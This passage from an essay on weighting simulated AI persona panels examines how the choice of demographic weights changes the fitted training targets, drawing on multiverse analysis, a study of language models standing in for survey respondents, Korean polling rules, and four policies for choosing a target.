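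Readers may also mistake the share of schemes that agree for a probability. Two of the three schemes in the example put the railway ahead of the tax cut, but that does not mean there is a two-thirds chance that the public prefers it. If the team added two more polls with the same party shares as Gallup, only two schemes in five would favour the railway, although its support would be the same. Rohrer and colleagues discuss a stricter reading, in which any result from a justified analysis counts as possible, however few analyses produce it. That reading suits weights well, but one bad scheme can then widen the range for no good reason.

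People will still disagree about what belongs on the list. Rohrer and colleagues describe two teams that analysed the same data on teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. One concluded that any association was small. The other rejected some of the first team's choices and found a substantial negative association between social media and girls' well-being. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* suggests collecting the options from many people, because authors can otherwise add or omit analyses selectively. Before collecting votes, a panel's designer could ask outsiders to propose weighting schemes, including people from groups that the preferred scheme would give less weight.

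The objection is a good reason to keep the list of weighting schemes short and to give a reason for each. A report still needs more than one scheme, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the choice changed the fitted target values.

### A weight test worth copying

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) report a test of this kind in *Plausible but Not Valid*. They had 37 language models answer a questionnaire in place of Lithuanian employees, and scored how closely each model's answers resembled those of 263 real employees. The score had five parts, including the distribution of answers and the correlations between questions. They weighted these parts, not people, so their results aren't evidence about demographic weighting, but the way they reported the results is useful here.

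They also scored a purely statistical model that generates answers with realistic distributions and correlations. One version used data from all 263 employees, and another used data only from employees outside the group it simulated. The second column below gives the total variation distance from the default weights.

| Weights on the parts of the score | Distance from default | Rank correlation with default ranking | Best language model | Statistical model, all employees | Statistical model, other employees |
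|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | – | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Equal | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Correlations and reliability only | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| More on indirect effects and group differences | 0.30 | – | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

The statistical model with data from everyone beat all 37 language models under every set of weights, so Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė could state that result without defending their weights. This version had an advantage, however, because its data included the answers it was scored against. The result of the fairer comparison, with the version that lacked those answers, depended on the weights, and they report this dependence too.

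The ranking of the language models barely changed under equal weights but changed a lot when only correlations and reliability counted. Switching to equal weights moved only a tenth of the total weight, so a correlation of 0.99 for that scheme alone would have been weak evidence that the ranking was stable. A team with a simulated panel should likewise include at least one defensible weighting scheme that differs substantially from its own.

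### What pollsters' rules add

South Korea regulates the weights in election polls. According to Song and Hong, pollsters there must weight by sex, age group and region to match the electorate, using the resident register. They may use either poststratification or raking, and the weighting ratio for each group must be between 0.7 and 1.5, which limits how much they can correct for a group with too few respondents.

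The same limits would be sensible for a simulated panel, where generating more personas costs almost nothing. They would have ruled out the invented town's weight of 3.5 for older people without a degree. But they do little to settle which population figures to use, because they let a group's weight fall by up to 30 per cent or rise by up to 50 per cent. If the groups that lose weight make up 62.5 per cent of the panel, a scheme can move 18.75 per cent of the total weight and stay within them. Switching Clinton's poll to Gallup's party shares multiplied Democrats' weight by 0.70, Republicans' by 1.00 and everyone else's by 1.41. All three figures fall within the Korean limits, yet the switch cut Harris's lead by eight points.

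The American Association for Public Opinion Research's code asks pollsters to disclose the population, the source of the sample, the wording of the questions, and how they calculated the weights, including the variables and the source of the population figures. Song and Hong want similar information from companies that publish personas, including the source and date of the official statistics, the definition of the population, and the method used to divide personas among cells. They also advise users to repeat the comparison with current statistics.

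A report on a simulated panel needs one more disclosure, because a language model supplied the answers. In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) study chatbots that consult simulated people before answering a contested question. The chatbot picks a suitable population, asks a few simulated members for their views and combines the replies. Kraiczy and colleagues say the chatbot should also report openly whose viewpoints the answer reflects.

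They prove that a fairly small random sample can represent a very large population. Suppose the chatbot consults ten simulated people, and a group with similar views makes up 14 per cent of the population. By their formula, for a population of eight billion, a sample of about 9,000 people is enough to ensure, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least one of the ten has a view reasonably close to the group's. For the United States, about 8,000 is enough.

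The guarantee depends on how closely each simulation's answers match those of the person it represents, which the experiments did not measure. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B answered for 310 Americans chosen to resemble the population, and the researchers treated its answers as the true views. An accurate label for these data would be "answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave for 310 American profiles". It would be an overstatement to describe them, or a target utility fitted to simulated votes, as "the views of Americans".

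### Four ways to settle on a target

Even with a full report, a developer who trains one model has to choose one target.

The simplest policy is to fix an official weighting scheme before collecting any votes. That way, nobody can pick weights to get a preferred result, and critics know whom to hold responsible. This policy works best when a law or a public mandate already defines the population, as Korean election law does for polls. But an official scheme can look like the only possible one, so the developer should still publish the results under the alternatives.

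Another policy is to average over the schemes. This is attractive when several polls measure the same quantity with different errors, because their average is usually more accurate than one poll picked at random. But averaging still involves a choice of weights. The panel share is a weighted sum, so averaging it over three schemes gives the same result as using their average weights. In the example, the average weights are about 34, 31 and 35 per cent for A, B and neither, and the railway beats the tax cut by 50.8 to 49.2. If the team adds two more polls that match Gallup's shares, the railway's average share falls to 49.8 per cent and the tax cut wins. If the schemes serve different purposes, their average may not represent any population of interest.

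A more cautious developer could train only on pairs where every weighting scheme gives the same majority. Supporters of each scheme would then agree with every majority in the training data, which is a strong defence if the model has to serve people who distrust one another. In the example, this removes only the pair that sets the railway against the tax cut.

The fit still ranks the two outcomes without the question, using their votes against the other three outcomes. The remaining nine votes put the railway 0.14 ahead with no party weights and 0.07 behind with the Gallup shares. The developer would have to check such pairs after training, and perhaps train the model towards an even split on them.

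A stricter version keeps only pairs with a majority in every cell, but it fails when cells are small. Suppose 70 per cent of the people in each of 20 cells prefer an outcome, and the panel has ten personas per cell. The outcome would win a majority in all 20 cells only about 4 per cent of the time, so chance alone would remove nearly all such pairs. The stricter version also removes the most divisive questions, which may be the ones where the developer most needs a target.

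The last policy is to publish every vote with its profile and let others choose the weights. *Increasing the Transparency of Research Papers with Explorable Multiverse Analyses* (2019) presents papers in which readers can switch between analyses on the page, and a panel's votes could be presented the same way. The personas are fictitious, so publishing their profiles doesn't raise the privacy problems that real survey records do. In *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice*, users can change the population that the chatbot consults.

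This policy is most useful when people disagree about who should count, because each person can see what their own answer implies. But published votes can't represent a group the panel left out, and few people can retrain a model to match the weights they prefer. If users choose the population each time, some will choose one that already agrees with them. The developer also has to choose a default, which most users will probably never change.

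Most teams would probably do best to train on one weighting scheme, fixed in advance, and publish the votes along with the results under the other schemes. If several good polls disagree about a party's share, the fixed scheme can use their average. Training only on pairs on which the schemes agree makes more sense when the developer would rather have no target on a question than a disputed one.
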